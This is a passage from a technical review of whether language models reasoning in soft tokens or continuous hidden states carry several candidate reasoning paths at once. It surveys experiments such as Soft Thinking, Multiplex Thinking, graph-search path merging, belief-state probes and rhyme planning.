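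Coconut returns the hidden state unchanged, but HybridAgent first passes it through a small adapter. During training, the adapter learns to turn the hidden state into the embedding of the next token in a written solution. At first sight, this should rule out superposition, because each target is a single token. But one part of the training loss is the squared distance to the target embedding, and when the next token is uncertain, the output $r$ that minimises the expected squared distance is an average:

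$$\arg\min_r\ \sum_k p_k\,\|r-e_k\|^2=\sum_k p_k e_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $e_k$ its embedding. This is the formula for a soft token. If wug and zug were equally likely to come next, the best output for this part of the loss would lie halfway between them. The mixture would be over the next word, however, and most uncertainty about the next word concerns phrasing, not which line of reasoning to follow.

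Zou, Qi and colleagues make the vectors readable by replacing each one with the nearest token in the vocabulary, and they report that the resulting text fits the reasoning around it. This is useful for monitoring, but it can't reveal superposition, because a vector that was 55 per cent "wug" and 45 per cent "zug" would appear only as "wug". A first test for superposition would be to list the five tokens nearest to each vector and check whether the next vectors follow from more than one of them.

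*Recycler* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) keeps the written token and adds to it. At each step, an adapter combines the chosen token's embedding with the previous hidden state and feeds both forward. The model still writes out every token it chooses, but the hidden state can retain traces of the tokens it did not choose. ByteDance reports that the method outperforms models with two to three times as many parameters, and that the gains are largest when training includes the hidden-state feedback from early on.

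The headline results for both systems concern accuracy and efficiency, and neither abstract claims a parallel search. Whether their vectors hold several lines of reasoning appears to be an open question. Recycler would be especially useful to test because its feedback can be part of pretraining from the start. If pretraining on one token at a time stops fine-tuned models from keeping alternatives, a model that has always received its own hidden states should be more likely to keep them.

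## Experiments that feed pretrained models weighted mixtures of tokens

A pretrained model can't use its own hidden states as input without further training. When Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tried this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B in *Soft Thinking*, it solved none of the test problems and ran to the length limit every time. Averages of token embeddings are much closer to a pretrained model's normal input, so researchers can use them to look for superposition in off-the-shelf models.

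### A soft token worked out

A soft token, $\tilde e=\sum_k p_k\,e_k$, is an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model has just assigned. Suppose a model is working out 43 × 34 and is about to write the number it will multiply by first. It gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.4. Ordinary sampling would feed back the embedding of only one of them, whereas the soft token, $0.6e_4+0.4e_{30}$, includes both.

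The test is the model's next-token prediction after the soft token. Let $P_4$ and $P_{30}$ be its next-token probabilities after each number alone. A model that extended both branches in proportion to their weights would predict $0.6P_4+0.4P_{30}$. Treating each number as a single token, if 172 has a probability of 0.9 after "4" and 1,290 has a probability of 0.9 after "30", this model would give them probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.36. A model that used only the heavier number would give 172 about 0.9 and 1,290 almost nothing.

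### Soft Thinking and its reported gains

In Soft Thinking, the model reasons in soft tokens and then writes its answer in ordinary text. Each soft token mixes only the 10 or 15 most probable tokens, which keeps out noise from the rest of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues say the method preserves a superposition of possible next steps and so explores several reasoning paths in parallel.

Their argument starts from the fact that the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the reasoning chains that could lead to it. They replace the sum over the first token $t$ with a single evaluation at the average token,

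$$\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)\;\approx\;p\Big(y\;\Big|\;x,\ \sum_t p(t\mid x)\,t\Big),$$

and repeat this at every step. The two sides are equal if the model's answer probabilities are linear in its input, which is close to the assumption that Gozeten and colleagues make about mixtures. Zhang and colleagues don't measure the error or put a bound on it. QwQ-32B has 64 layers, each with nonlinear operations, so there is no general reason to expect the error to be small.

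The method improved average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Sampled text (%) | Soft Thinking (%) | Change in length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8 | 86.3 | −11.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 | 83.0 | −22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 | 82.4 | −17.9 |

On three programming benchmarks, the gains were between 0.5 and 0.9 points. The lengths count only correct solutions.

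Soft Thinking's largest gain was 2.5 points, for QwQ-32B, and about two thirds of it comes from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Soft Thinking solved 25 of them, while greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, solved 24.

The gain also depends on a stopping rule. Models fed soft tokens for a long time tend to repeat themselves, so Zhang and colleagues added Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model has been nearly certain of the next token for a set number of steps in a row. Without it, QwQ-32B with Soft Thinking scored 73.3 per cent on AIME and 57.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 76.9 and 62.0 for sampled text. With Cold Stop, Soft Thinking scored 83.3 and 62.7. Zhang and colleagues tried four values for each of the rule's two settings and reported the best combination, but they don't report results for sampled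 text with the same rule.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reran Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B and found no gain in accuracy. It scored 96.5 to 96.8 per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and about 76 per cent on AIME, compared with 97.1 and 77.3 per cent for ordinary text. It used 2 to 12 per cent fewer tokens.

### Comparing a mixture with its strongest word

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested Soft Thinking on eight benchmarks with three 32-billion-parameter models, using Zhang and colleagues' code. The last column shows results for a version with added randomness.

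| Model | Greedy text (%) | Sampled text (%) | Soft tokens (%) | Soft tokens with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

Wu and colleagues found that plain soft tokens did worse than sampled text in every model. The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results may come from Cold Stop, which Wu and colleagues leave out of their description of the method. Their scores for QwQ-32B, 76.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 57.7 on LiveCodeBench, are close to the 73.3 and 57.0 that Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop.

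To find out why soft tokens did worse, Wu and colleagues collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B. For the steps where the soft token was a real mixture, they ran the model on the soft token, on its most probable token alone, and on its second most probable token alone. They compared the predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which (with base-2 logarithms) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The prediction after the soft token was nearly always the same as the one after the most probable token, and often almost as different as possible from the one after the second.

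This is less conclusive than it sounds, because most mixtures give one word much more weight than the other. Suppose a model extended both words in proportion to their weights, and the two words led to entirely different next tokens. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its prediction would differ from the top word's by 0.05 and from the second word's by 0.76. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the figures would be 0.24 and 0.40. Only fairly even mixtures can therefore distinguish a model that extends both words from one that extends a single word.

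Wu and colleagues next tested such a mixture. They chose steps where the two leading tokens led to very different predictions, weighted the tokens 0.6 and 0.4, and applied the logit lens at every layer. They then counted how many of the top five tokens from each single-word run appeared in the mixture's top ten, which had room for both sets. In the first two or three layers, both words' continuations became more prominent. After that, the more heavily weighted word's continuations rose until all five were present, while the other word's faded but didn't vanish, because the two words share some continuations.

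This experiment is the best evidence that a pretrained model narrows a mixture to one word within a single pass. The early-layer readings are the least reliable, since the logit lens often works poorly there. It is also unclear why the mixture narrows to the first word, which had the larger weight but was also the word to which the model gave a higher probability in that context. Reversing the weights would separate the two explanations.

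Wu and colleagues conclude that soft thinking is close to greedy decoding because the model follows its most probable word, which makes the same line of reasoning still more probable at the next step. They found that the top tokens of a soft chain matched a greedy chain more closely than sampled text did, though the match weakened as the chain grew longer. Greedy behaviour explains the DeepSeek model's poor score well, but not the score of QwQ-32B, where greedy text beat soft tokens by 2.6 points. The extra words in the mixture seem to have lowered QwQ-32B's score somewhat.

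### Inputs that were already almost single words

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made a similar comparison, replacing the soft token with its top token at every fiftieth step of a soft chain and measuring how much the hidden states changed. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B, a smaller model. The entropy of the layer-by-layer predictions was also nearly identical for soft chains and ordinary ones.

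But the soft tokens contained little besides their top word. The entropy of their weights averaged 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in Qwen2-1.5B (a nat is the unit of entropy when calculated with natural logarithms). In a two-word mixture, those averages would correspond to weights of about 0.96/0.04 and 0.98/0.02. If the embeddings are orthogonal and equal in length, a 0.96/0.04 mixture already has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its top word before it enters the first layer, compared with 0.83 for a 0.6/0.4 mixture. We should therefore expect high similarity inside the network whether or not the model can process a mixture.

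The values also varied widely around these averages. For QwQ-32B, the standard deviation was 0.34 nats, almost twice the mean, so the mixture must have been close to a single word at most steps and much more mixed at a few. Those few steps are where a parallel search could happen, and an average over all steps is a poor measure of them.

### Equal weights and the effect of pretraining

To avoid this problem, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave every token in the mixture the same weight. They combined randomly chosen tokens in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and measured the entropy of the logit-lens predictions across the layers. The entropy dropped sharply in the final layers, however many tokens the mixture contained. In a copy of the model with random parameters, it stayed near its maximum. Across checkpoints from Pythia's training, the final-layer entropy fell gradually.

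Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that next-token pretraining teaches models to commit to one token, which collapses the superposition. The link to pretraining is clear, but a model can have low output entropy without losing part of the input. A trained model usually makes a fairly confident prediction, while a random network spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary whatever the input, giving an entropy of about 10.8 nats for 50,000 tokens. If a trained model given an equal mixture of $k$ words averaged its predictions for each word, its output entropy would exceed the average entropy of those predictions by at most $\ln k$, or 0.7 nats for two words and 2.3 for ten. The experiment doesn't compare the prediction for the mixture with the predictions for each word alone. That comparison would show whether the confident prediction came from one word or several.

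In an appendix experiment, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mixed the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens in equal parts and compared the result with the top token alone. In both QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B, the predictions became nearly identical in the middle layers. This is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities, because the top token made up only a fifteenth of the largest mixture. It also suggests an answer to the question that Wu and colleagues' test left open. Since all the tokens in the mixture had equal weight, the layers must be using something else to favour the top token, presumably the earlier text that made it the most probable.

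However, mixing tokens in equal parts throughout a reasoning chain can lower accuracy. With three tokens, QwQ-32B scored 94.0 per cent on MATH500 instead of 97.1 and used 25 per cent more tokens than with ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues found that with five, its AIME score fell to 6.7 per cent. Even if each step removes most traces of the extra tokens, the remaining disturbance can apparently build up over thousands of steps.

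### Several drafts from one mixed input

A year before Soft Thinking, *Superposed Decoding* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) generated several different continuations from one stream of mixed inputs. Its purpose was to offer users a choice of autocomplete suggestions without running the model once for each.

The method starts three drafts with the three most probable tokens after the prompt. It averages the embeddings of those tokens, weighted by each draft's probability, and feeds the average to Llama-2-7B, which returns a single set of predictions. The method then adds each of the three most probable predicted tokens to each draft, keeps the best three of the nine resulting candidates, and repeats.

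One set of predictions can't show which word belongs to which draft, so Shen and colleagues use n-gram models, which are tables of how often short word sequences occur, built here from 200,000 documents. These models score how well each candidate word follows the last few words of each draft. The drafts are stored as text outside the network, so the network never has to distinguish between them. Superposed Decoding differs in this way from the search that Zhu and colleagues describe, in which the vector is the only record of the frontier.

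The naturalness of the drafts was measured by their perplexity under a larger model, where lower is better. The three drafts scored 5.0, 8.0 and 10.1, compared with 5.2 for ordinary sampling and 3.8 for greedy text. The first draft is comparable to ordinary sampling and the others are clearly worse, as one might expect if the model mostly follows the strongest draft.

When Shen and colleagues switched off the n-gram models for two sets of factual questions, three drafts still found the right answer more often than one draft did. But the first token of each draft comes from an ordinary prediction, before any mixing, so the mixed inputs contribute nothing to one-token answers.

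To test directly whether the model treats a mixture as the sum of its parts, they also compared its output for the mixture with the weighted sum of its outputs for the separate tokens. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.6 over the first ten steps. A single-threaded model, which uses only the most heavily weighted token, could also reach this similarity. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three separate outputs are orthogonal and equally long, its cosine similarity would be $0.5/\sqrt{0.38}$, or about 0.81.

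The wording of the drafts largely explains the apparent conflict with Wu and colleagues. In two drafts for a prompt about the Titanic, the ship "hit" an iceberg, and in a third it "struck" one. The same next words suit either verb, so the model can predict suitable words for all three drafts while attending to only one. Wu and colleagues chose steps where the two words led to very different predictions, and there the weaker word's influence faded.

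Even a network with perfectly linear logits would favour words that suit every draft. Averaging logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$P_{\text{mix}}(v)\ \propto\ P_A(v)^{0.6}\,P_B(v)^{0.4}.$$

Suppose draft A gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01, draft B gives them 0.01, 0.10 and 0.89, and the drafts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Running the drafts separately and averaging their probabilities with these weights would give 0.54, 0.10 and 0.36. Averaging their logits instead gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, so the second word, which neither draft prefers, becomes about three times as likely. This may partly explain why, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, their drafts differ more in syntax than in meaning.

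### Adding randomness

If a model follows the top word of each mixture, changing which word is on top should change its reasoning. Wu and colleagues did this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds a random number $g_k$ to each log-probability before computing the weights:

$$y_k=\frac{\exp\big((g_k+\log p_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((g_j+\log p_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across tokens. In the multiplication example, with $\tau=0.5$ and random draws of 0.1 for "4" and 1.2 for "30", the weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8. Over many draws, "30" gets the larger weight 40 per cent of the time, as often as ordinary sampling would pick it.

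With this noise, soft tokens beat sampled text by 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4 points in the three models. Most of the gain over plain soft tokens (7.4 points in the DeepSeek model) only brings the method back to the level of ordinary sampling. The small remainder may come from the other words in the mixture, but it may also come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues chose $\tau$ after trying seven values. They attribute the benefit to the richer information in each input and don't claim that the noise creates parallel reasoning.

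### Reinforcement learning on soft tokens

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, trained models with three and eight billion parameters to reason in soft tokens, rewarding them mainly for correct final answers. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, so they added random noise, somewhat smaller than a typical embedding, to each input vector. They also trained a "fuzzy" version, which adds the same noise to what is practically a single token's embedding.

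The fuzzy version is a useful control because it has the noise but almost no mixing. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for two Llama models, one trained on similar math problems and one on the easier GSM8K. All models reasoned in ordinary written tokens during the test.

| Tokens used in training | 3B: one greedy try (%) | 3B: at least one of 32 right (%) | 8B: one greedy try (%) | 8B: at least one of 32 right (%) |
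|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.0 | 82.0 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| Ordinary | 49.1 | 78.7 | 20.2 | 45.4 |
| Single token plus noise | 48.5 | 81.5 | 44.6 | 83.1 |
| Soft token plus noise | 44.5 | 82.2 | 44.7 | 83.9 |

Training with ordinary tokens made the models' attempts less varied, so fewer problems had at least one correct answer in 32 tries. It also made the 8B model much worse at the harder problems. Noisy training avoided both effects about as well with single tokens as with mixtures. The mixtures were probably close to single tokens anyway, because Butt and colleagues computed them at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities. For example, it turns probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04 into 0.998 and 0.002.

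The models also generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at test time, however they were trained. If training had taught them to search several paths through soft tokens, removing those tokens should have lowered their performance. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* therefore supports training with noisy inputs but offers no evidence of parallel paths. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly to increase exploration during training, and uses ordinary tokens afterwards.

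*SofT-GRPO* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with Gumbel noise. It repeats the claim that soft tokens explore trajectories in parallel, but acknowledges that they are still limited in what they can express and that reasoning can degrade or become repetitive when a model receives unfamiliar mixtures.

### Supervised mixtures

A model can also be trained to produce particular mixtures. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, define each latent token as a superposition over the vocabulary, because raw hidden states differ too much from the embeddings a pretrained model can interpret. They report higher entropy at each latent step than in written reasoning, and conclude that the latent chain combines several reasoning chains instead of compressing one.

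High entropy alone can't establish that a vector holds several candidate solutions, because the vector may instead combine successive words from a single chain, such as "43", "times" and "4", as in CoLaR. Removing one solution's words from the vector and following the later steps would show whether the alternatives are real.

### Multiplex Thinking

In *Multiplex Thinking*, Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026) randomly sample the tokens in each mixture, much as Gozeten and colleagues did. At each step they draw $K$ tokens independently, usually three, and combine their embeddings. When one token has most of the probability, all three draws tend to match, and the input is then an ordinary token. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, the draws all match 88 per cent of the time. At 0.6 and 0.4, they match only 28 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning requires a probability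 for each mixture, which is the product of the probabilities of its draws.

They tested the method on six mathematics benchmarks with a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The averages separate the effect of the mixtures from that of training.

| Method | Token limit | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written text | 4,096 | 35.8 |
| Written text after reinforcement learning | 4,096 | 37.7 |
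| Wu and colleagues' noisy soft tokens | 4,096 | 40.3 |
| Multiplex, no training | 4,096 | 40.5 |
| Multiplex after reinforcement learning | 4,096 | 41.6 |
| Written text | 5,120 | 39.6 |

About four fifths of the gain over written text appears without any training. The last row suggests that much of this gain may come from mixed chains being shorter, so that more of them finish within the limit of 4,096 tokens. That limit is tight for these problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, correct solutions to AIME problems averaged well over 6,000 tokens, though the models were larger. Raising the limit by a quarter added 3.8 points to the score for written text, compared with the 4.7 points that untrained mixtures added. Tang and colleagues found that multiplex chains were shorter during training and attribute this to each token encoding several possible paths, but shorter chains could also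 come from less repetition or fewer digressions.

Multiplex Thinking also does better when a model gets many attempts. On AIME 2025, it solved about 55 per cent of problems at least once in 1,024 tries, compared with about 40 per cent for written text after reinforcement learning. This shows that the attempts are more varied, which is different from holding several paths within one attempt. Tang and colleagues conflate the two when they argue that a multiplex token encodes $K$ paths because its entropy is $K$ times that of an ordinary token. That entropy measures how unpredictable the draws are from one run to the next. The factor of $K$ is also an overestimate, because averaging discards the order of the draws. For three draws with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ordered draws have an entropy of 2.02 nats, but the average has only 1.23.

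The evidence in *Multiplex Thinking* consists of accuracy, entropy, length and sample reasoning chains. Nobody has reported running Wu and colleagues' comparison on a model trained this way, although it would need only three forward passes per step.

### Mixing words and mixing lines of reasoning

In the graph puzzles, one token names a node, which is all the information the search needs about a branch. In written reasoning, the state of an argument depends on all the preceding text, so a single word rarely identifies it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that high-entropy soft tokens mostly mixed prepositions, punctuation or formatting characters. An even mixture of "(" and "{" reflects uncertainty about notation rather than about how to solve the problem. The sample chain in *Multiplex Thinking* has similar cases, such as a mixture of "break" and "parse" where the model is about to analyse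 a question.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a model multiplying 43 by 34 gave weight to both 4 and 30 as the next multiplier before settling on 4. A full solution needs both products, so the choice affects only their order. Neither branch is a mistake that a search would have to abandon.

Even with real alternatives, word-by-word mixing can combine different stages of reasoning. Suppose one line of reasoning continues "43 × 4 = 172" and the other "43 × 30 = 43 × 3 × 10 = 1,290". Averaging the words after the first equals sign combines the first line's answer, 172, with 43, a number from the middle of the second line's calculation. Zhu and colleagues' search avoids this because every branch advances by exactly one edge per thought.

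Mixtures, like sums of nodes and distances, don't record which items belong together. If one position holds "4" and "30" and a later one holds "172" and "1,290", nothing shows which result belongs to which number. Matching weights, such as 0.6 on both "4" and "172", could label the pairs, but only if the weights were distinct and stayed the same from one position to the next. This is why Superposed Decoding needed an external record of its drafts, even over ten tokens.

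Some words mark a choice between methods, such as whether to begin a proof by assuming the opposite or by checking small cases. A mixture there could in principle carry both plans. Wu and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning alone could teach existing models to use such a mixture, since this training mostly builds on what a model can already do. They suggest changing the architecture or changing pretraining, for example by having models predict several tokens at once. Zhu and colleagues' construction shows that a transformer can extend a sum of candidates, so the architecture doesn't rule out using mixtures this way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest looking for superposition over whole strategies instead of single tokens.

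A direct test would use problems with two valid methods that produce different intermediate numbers. The experimenter would mix the opening words of the two methods in equal parts, let the model continue in soft tokens, and check whether both sets of numbers appear in its later predictions. Repeating the test with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, then reversing them, would show whether the mixture affects which method the model follows.

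## Evidence from ordinary transformers that reason without continuous thoughts

An ordinary transformer feeds back only its chosen token, but within a single pass each layer sends full vectors to the next. A model could therefore carry several candidates from layer to layer without continuous thoughts. Such a search would have to finish by the last layer, but it could use the hidden states at every position in the prompt. Researchers have found several candidates present at once in small models trained on graphs and random processes, and in large language models. Few have tested whether the model then extends each one.

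### Graph search from layer to layer

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small GPT-2-style models on directed graphs without cycles. The prompt gives the edges, a start node and a goal, and the model has to name the next node on a path to the goal. Randomly generated graphs rarely require a model to look more than two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed training graphs that required many different search distances and offered no easy cues. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer model was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes.

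To find out how the model worked, the researchers changed attention weights one at a time and noted which changes hurt its answer. For each weight that mattered, they replaced node names in the prompt to see which names the weight depended on. They did this for 2,000 problems and pieced together a diagram of the model's computation for each.

Nearly all the diagrams fitted a procedure that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a node at the edge of that set and adds that node's own set. On a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→…→9, the position for node 1 could fill up like this:

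| After layer | Nodes stored at position 1 | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 8 |

The first layer joins the two ends of each edge, and each later layer can double the distance covered. Path merging with $L$ layers therefore covers up to $2^{L-1}$ steps, which is 32 for six layers and 128 for eight. The same doubling lets a model of logarithmic depth solve reachability, but here the model learned it through training.

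Position 1 can jump from node 5 to node 9 only because position 5 has already collected the four steps from node 5. The search is therefore spread over the whole prompt, with a separate set of reached nodes for each starting node. A continuous thought in Zhu and colleagues' construction holds only the start node's set, so the construction needs eight thoughts for the same chain.

The trained model did not double its reach every time. Many merges joined smaller sets than the largest available. A model trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could also look 13 or 14 steps ahead, but no further. Saparov and colleagues point out that the model had more layers than it needed for its training graphs, so training did not require it to learn the fastest version.

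Undirected graphs allow a longer reach. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer with one vector per node, in which attention links two nodes when their stored sets of reachable nodes overlap. Two sets that each extend $r$ steps can overlap when their nodes are $2r$ steps apart, and copying the other node's set adds another $r$, so each layer triples the distance. Ye and colleagues prove that $L$ layers with non-negative weights handle distances up to $3^L$ and no further. Their trained two- and three-layer models were reliable up to the predicted 9 and 27 steps. In a directed graph, overlapping sets don't guarantee a path, because two nodes can both lead to a third without either leading to the other.

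Ma and Sojoudi built a version for directed graphs by hand, in which $k$ layers look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or 33 steps for eight layers. The vector at each edge's position in the prompt includes a count for every node reachable from that edge. These counts are stored as a weighted sum of node vectors, which is a superposition of the reachable nodes. Their proof about training doesn't cover these deeper networks.

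### Where learning failed

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of models that learned the task fell towards zero. Lack of depth is an unlikely cause, since eight layers are enough for path merging on any graph of up to 129 nodes. On 31-node graphs, the amount of training needed had no clear relation to model size, so larger models didn't consistently help either.

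Written steps made the task easier. Three-layer models learned to continue a written depth-first search at every graph size tested, but larger graphs were still harder for them.

Ye and colleagues explain one way that training goes wrong. Their standard two-layer transformers were almost perfect on random 20-node graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest distance in those chains is nine steps, which is within the limit for two layers of the simplified model. The failure came from training on graphs with distances beyond that limit. The model can't follow the whole path on those graphs, so training rewards the shortcut of guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. Models trained only on graphs within the limit learned the search.

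Path merging may also explain why the fine-tuned GPT-2 models answered ProsQA questions just as well without their thoughts. Merging can cover four steps, about the average for ProsQA, in three of GPT-2's 12 layers. However, each position in GPT-2 can attend only to earlier ones, so the order of the statements limits which sets it can merge. Saparov and colleagues' main models had no such restriction. Repeating their analysis on a fine-tuned GPT-2 would show whether it merges paths or uses some other shortcut.

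The evidence for path merging passes the first two of the three tests for superposition fairly well, because the attention depends on particular nodes and the answer depends on the attention. But Saparov and colleagues counted a problem as explained if merges carried every node on the correct path through to the output, whether or not the sets on wrong branches grew too. The early layers almost certainly extend wrong branches, because the information about which branch leads to the goal isn't available yet, but later layers might drop them.

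### Probabilities of hidden states

A model that predicts text also has to infer what is producing it, and there may be several possibilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from small random processes. Each process moves between hidden states and emits a token at every move. They then checked whether the network's vectors encoded the probability of each hidden state.

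One of their example processes repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three hidden states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, named after the digit that comes next. Suppose an observer initially considers the three states equally likely, then sees a 1. The process can't have been in $S_0$, which always emits a 0. It is twice as likely to have been in $S_1$, which always emits a 1, as in $S_R$, which does so half the time. Since $S_1$ leads to $S_R$ and $S_R$ leads to $S_0$, the observer now gives $S_R$ a probability of 2/3 and $S_0$ a probability of 1/3.

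| Digits seen | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three probabilities form a belief vector, $\eta$. When the observer sees token $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process emits $x$ and moves to state $j$ when it is in state $i$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The update moves every possible state forward at once and drops those that the new token rules out, so a network that computed it this way would be extending several candidates in parallel.

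The first and third rows of the table give the same prediction for the next digit but different beliefs. If the network stores the beliefs themselves, its vectors should differ between these rows even though its predictions are the same. Checking for this difference is a stricter test than the one Hao and colleagues used on ProsQA, which measured how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities.

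Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's hidden states to the correct beliefs. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and the map recovered it from the 64-entry vectors in the last layer. The result held when they fitted the map to a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they randomly reassigned the beliefs to the inputs, so it was not an artefact of the fitting.

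A second process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) and fitted the next-token predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). The network had therefore kept information about later tokens that was not needed to predict the next one.

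But for RRXOR, the map worked only on the hidden states of all the layers together, because the last layer had lost some distinctions that didn't affect the next token. Coconut feeds back only the last layer's vector as a continuous thought. An ordinary model may hold several candidates in its middle layers that its final hidden state doesn't carry forward, and fine-tuning would have to make that state keep them.

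The experiments show that the beliefs are readable, but Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses them to compute later beliefs. A transformer has access to all the earlier tokens, so it could compute each belief from scratch. Recurrent networks can't do this, because a single state carries all their information about earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Keenan Pepper that found the same beliefs in recurrent networks. The processes in their own experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expect natural language to need more hidden states than a model's vectors have dimensions, so a language model could store such beliefs only in compressed form.

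### Rhyme words chosen before the line

The best-known example in a large language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace which features led to a given output, then checked their findings by changing those features in the original model.

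In one prompt, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the last word only when Lindsey and colleagues did so at the line break. In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the added word 70 per cent of the time.

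The chosen word also shaped the words before it. The original line compared the character's hunger to a rabbit, and the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like". With those features suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

This is good evidence that two candidates were present and that at least one affected the output. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their substitute model missed the features. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

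Other models seem to do less of this. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the hidden state there with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the model to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, although that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer. When producing the rhyme, those two models attended to the last word of the first line and made little use of the information at the line break.

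Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter test for planning. A model passes only if its representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it. Qwen3-14B passes on short phrases. When the next noun is "accountant", features for that word help the model choose "an" instead of "a". When they changed the features for the rhyme sound in couplets, the model produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the rest of the line didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the original line did, so there was little sign that the model had written towards it.

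*What's the plan?* (2026) concludes that all models with at least one billion parameters plan implicitly. This is compatible with the weaker results at the line break because, according to Ma and Rui, the paper's steering experiments found that most open models keep the relevant information at the last word of the first line.

None of the results on open models shows that a model represents several candidate words at once. Ma and Rui's probe predicts the one word the model goes on to write. Hanna and Ameisen's features mostly represent a sound. A feature for "-ayed" fits "laid", "played" and "afraid", but it doesn't represent any of those words. Representing a constraint that many words satisfy is different from representing those words as candidates. In a search tree, representing that the answer is somewhere on the left branch is likewise different from representing the nodes on the frontier.

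### Several tasks in one prompt

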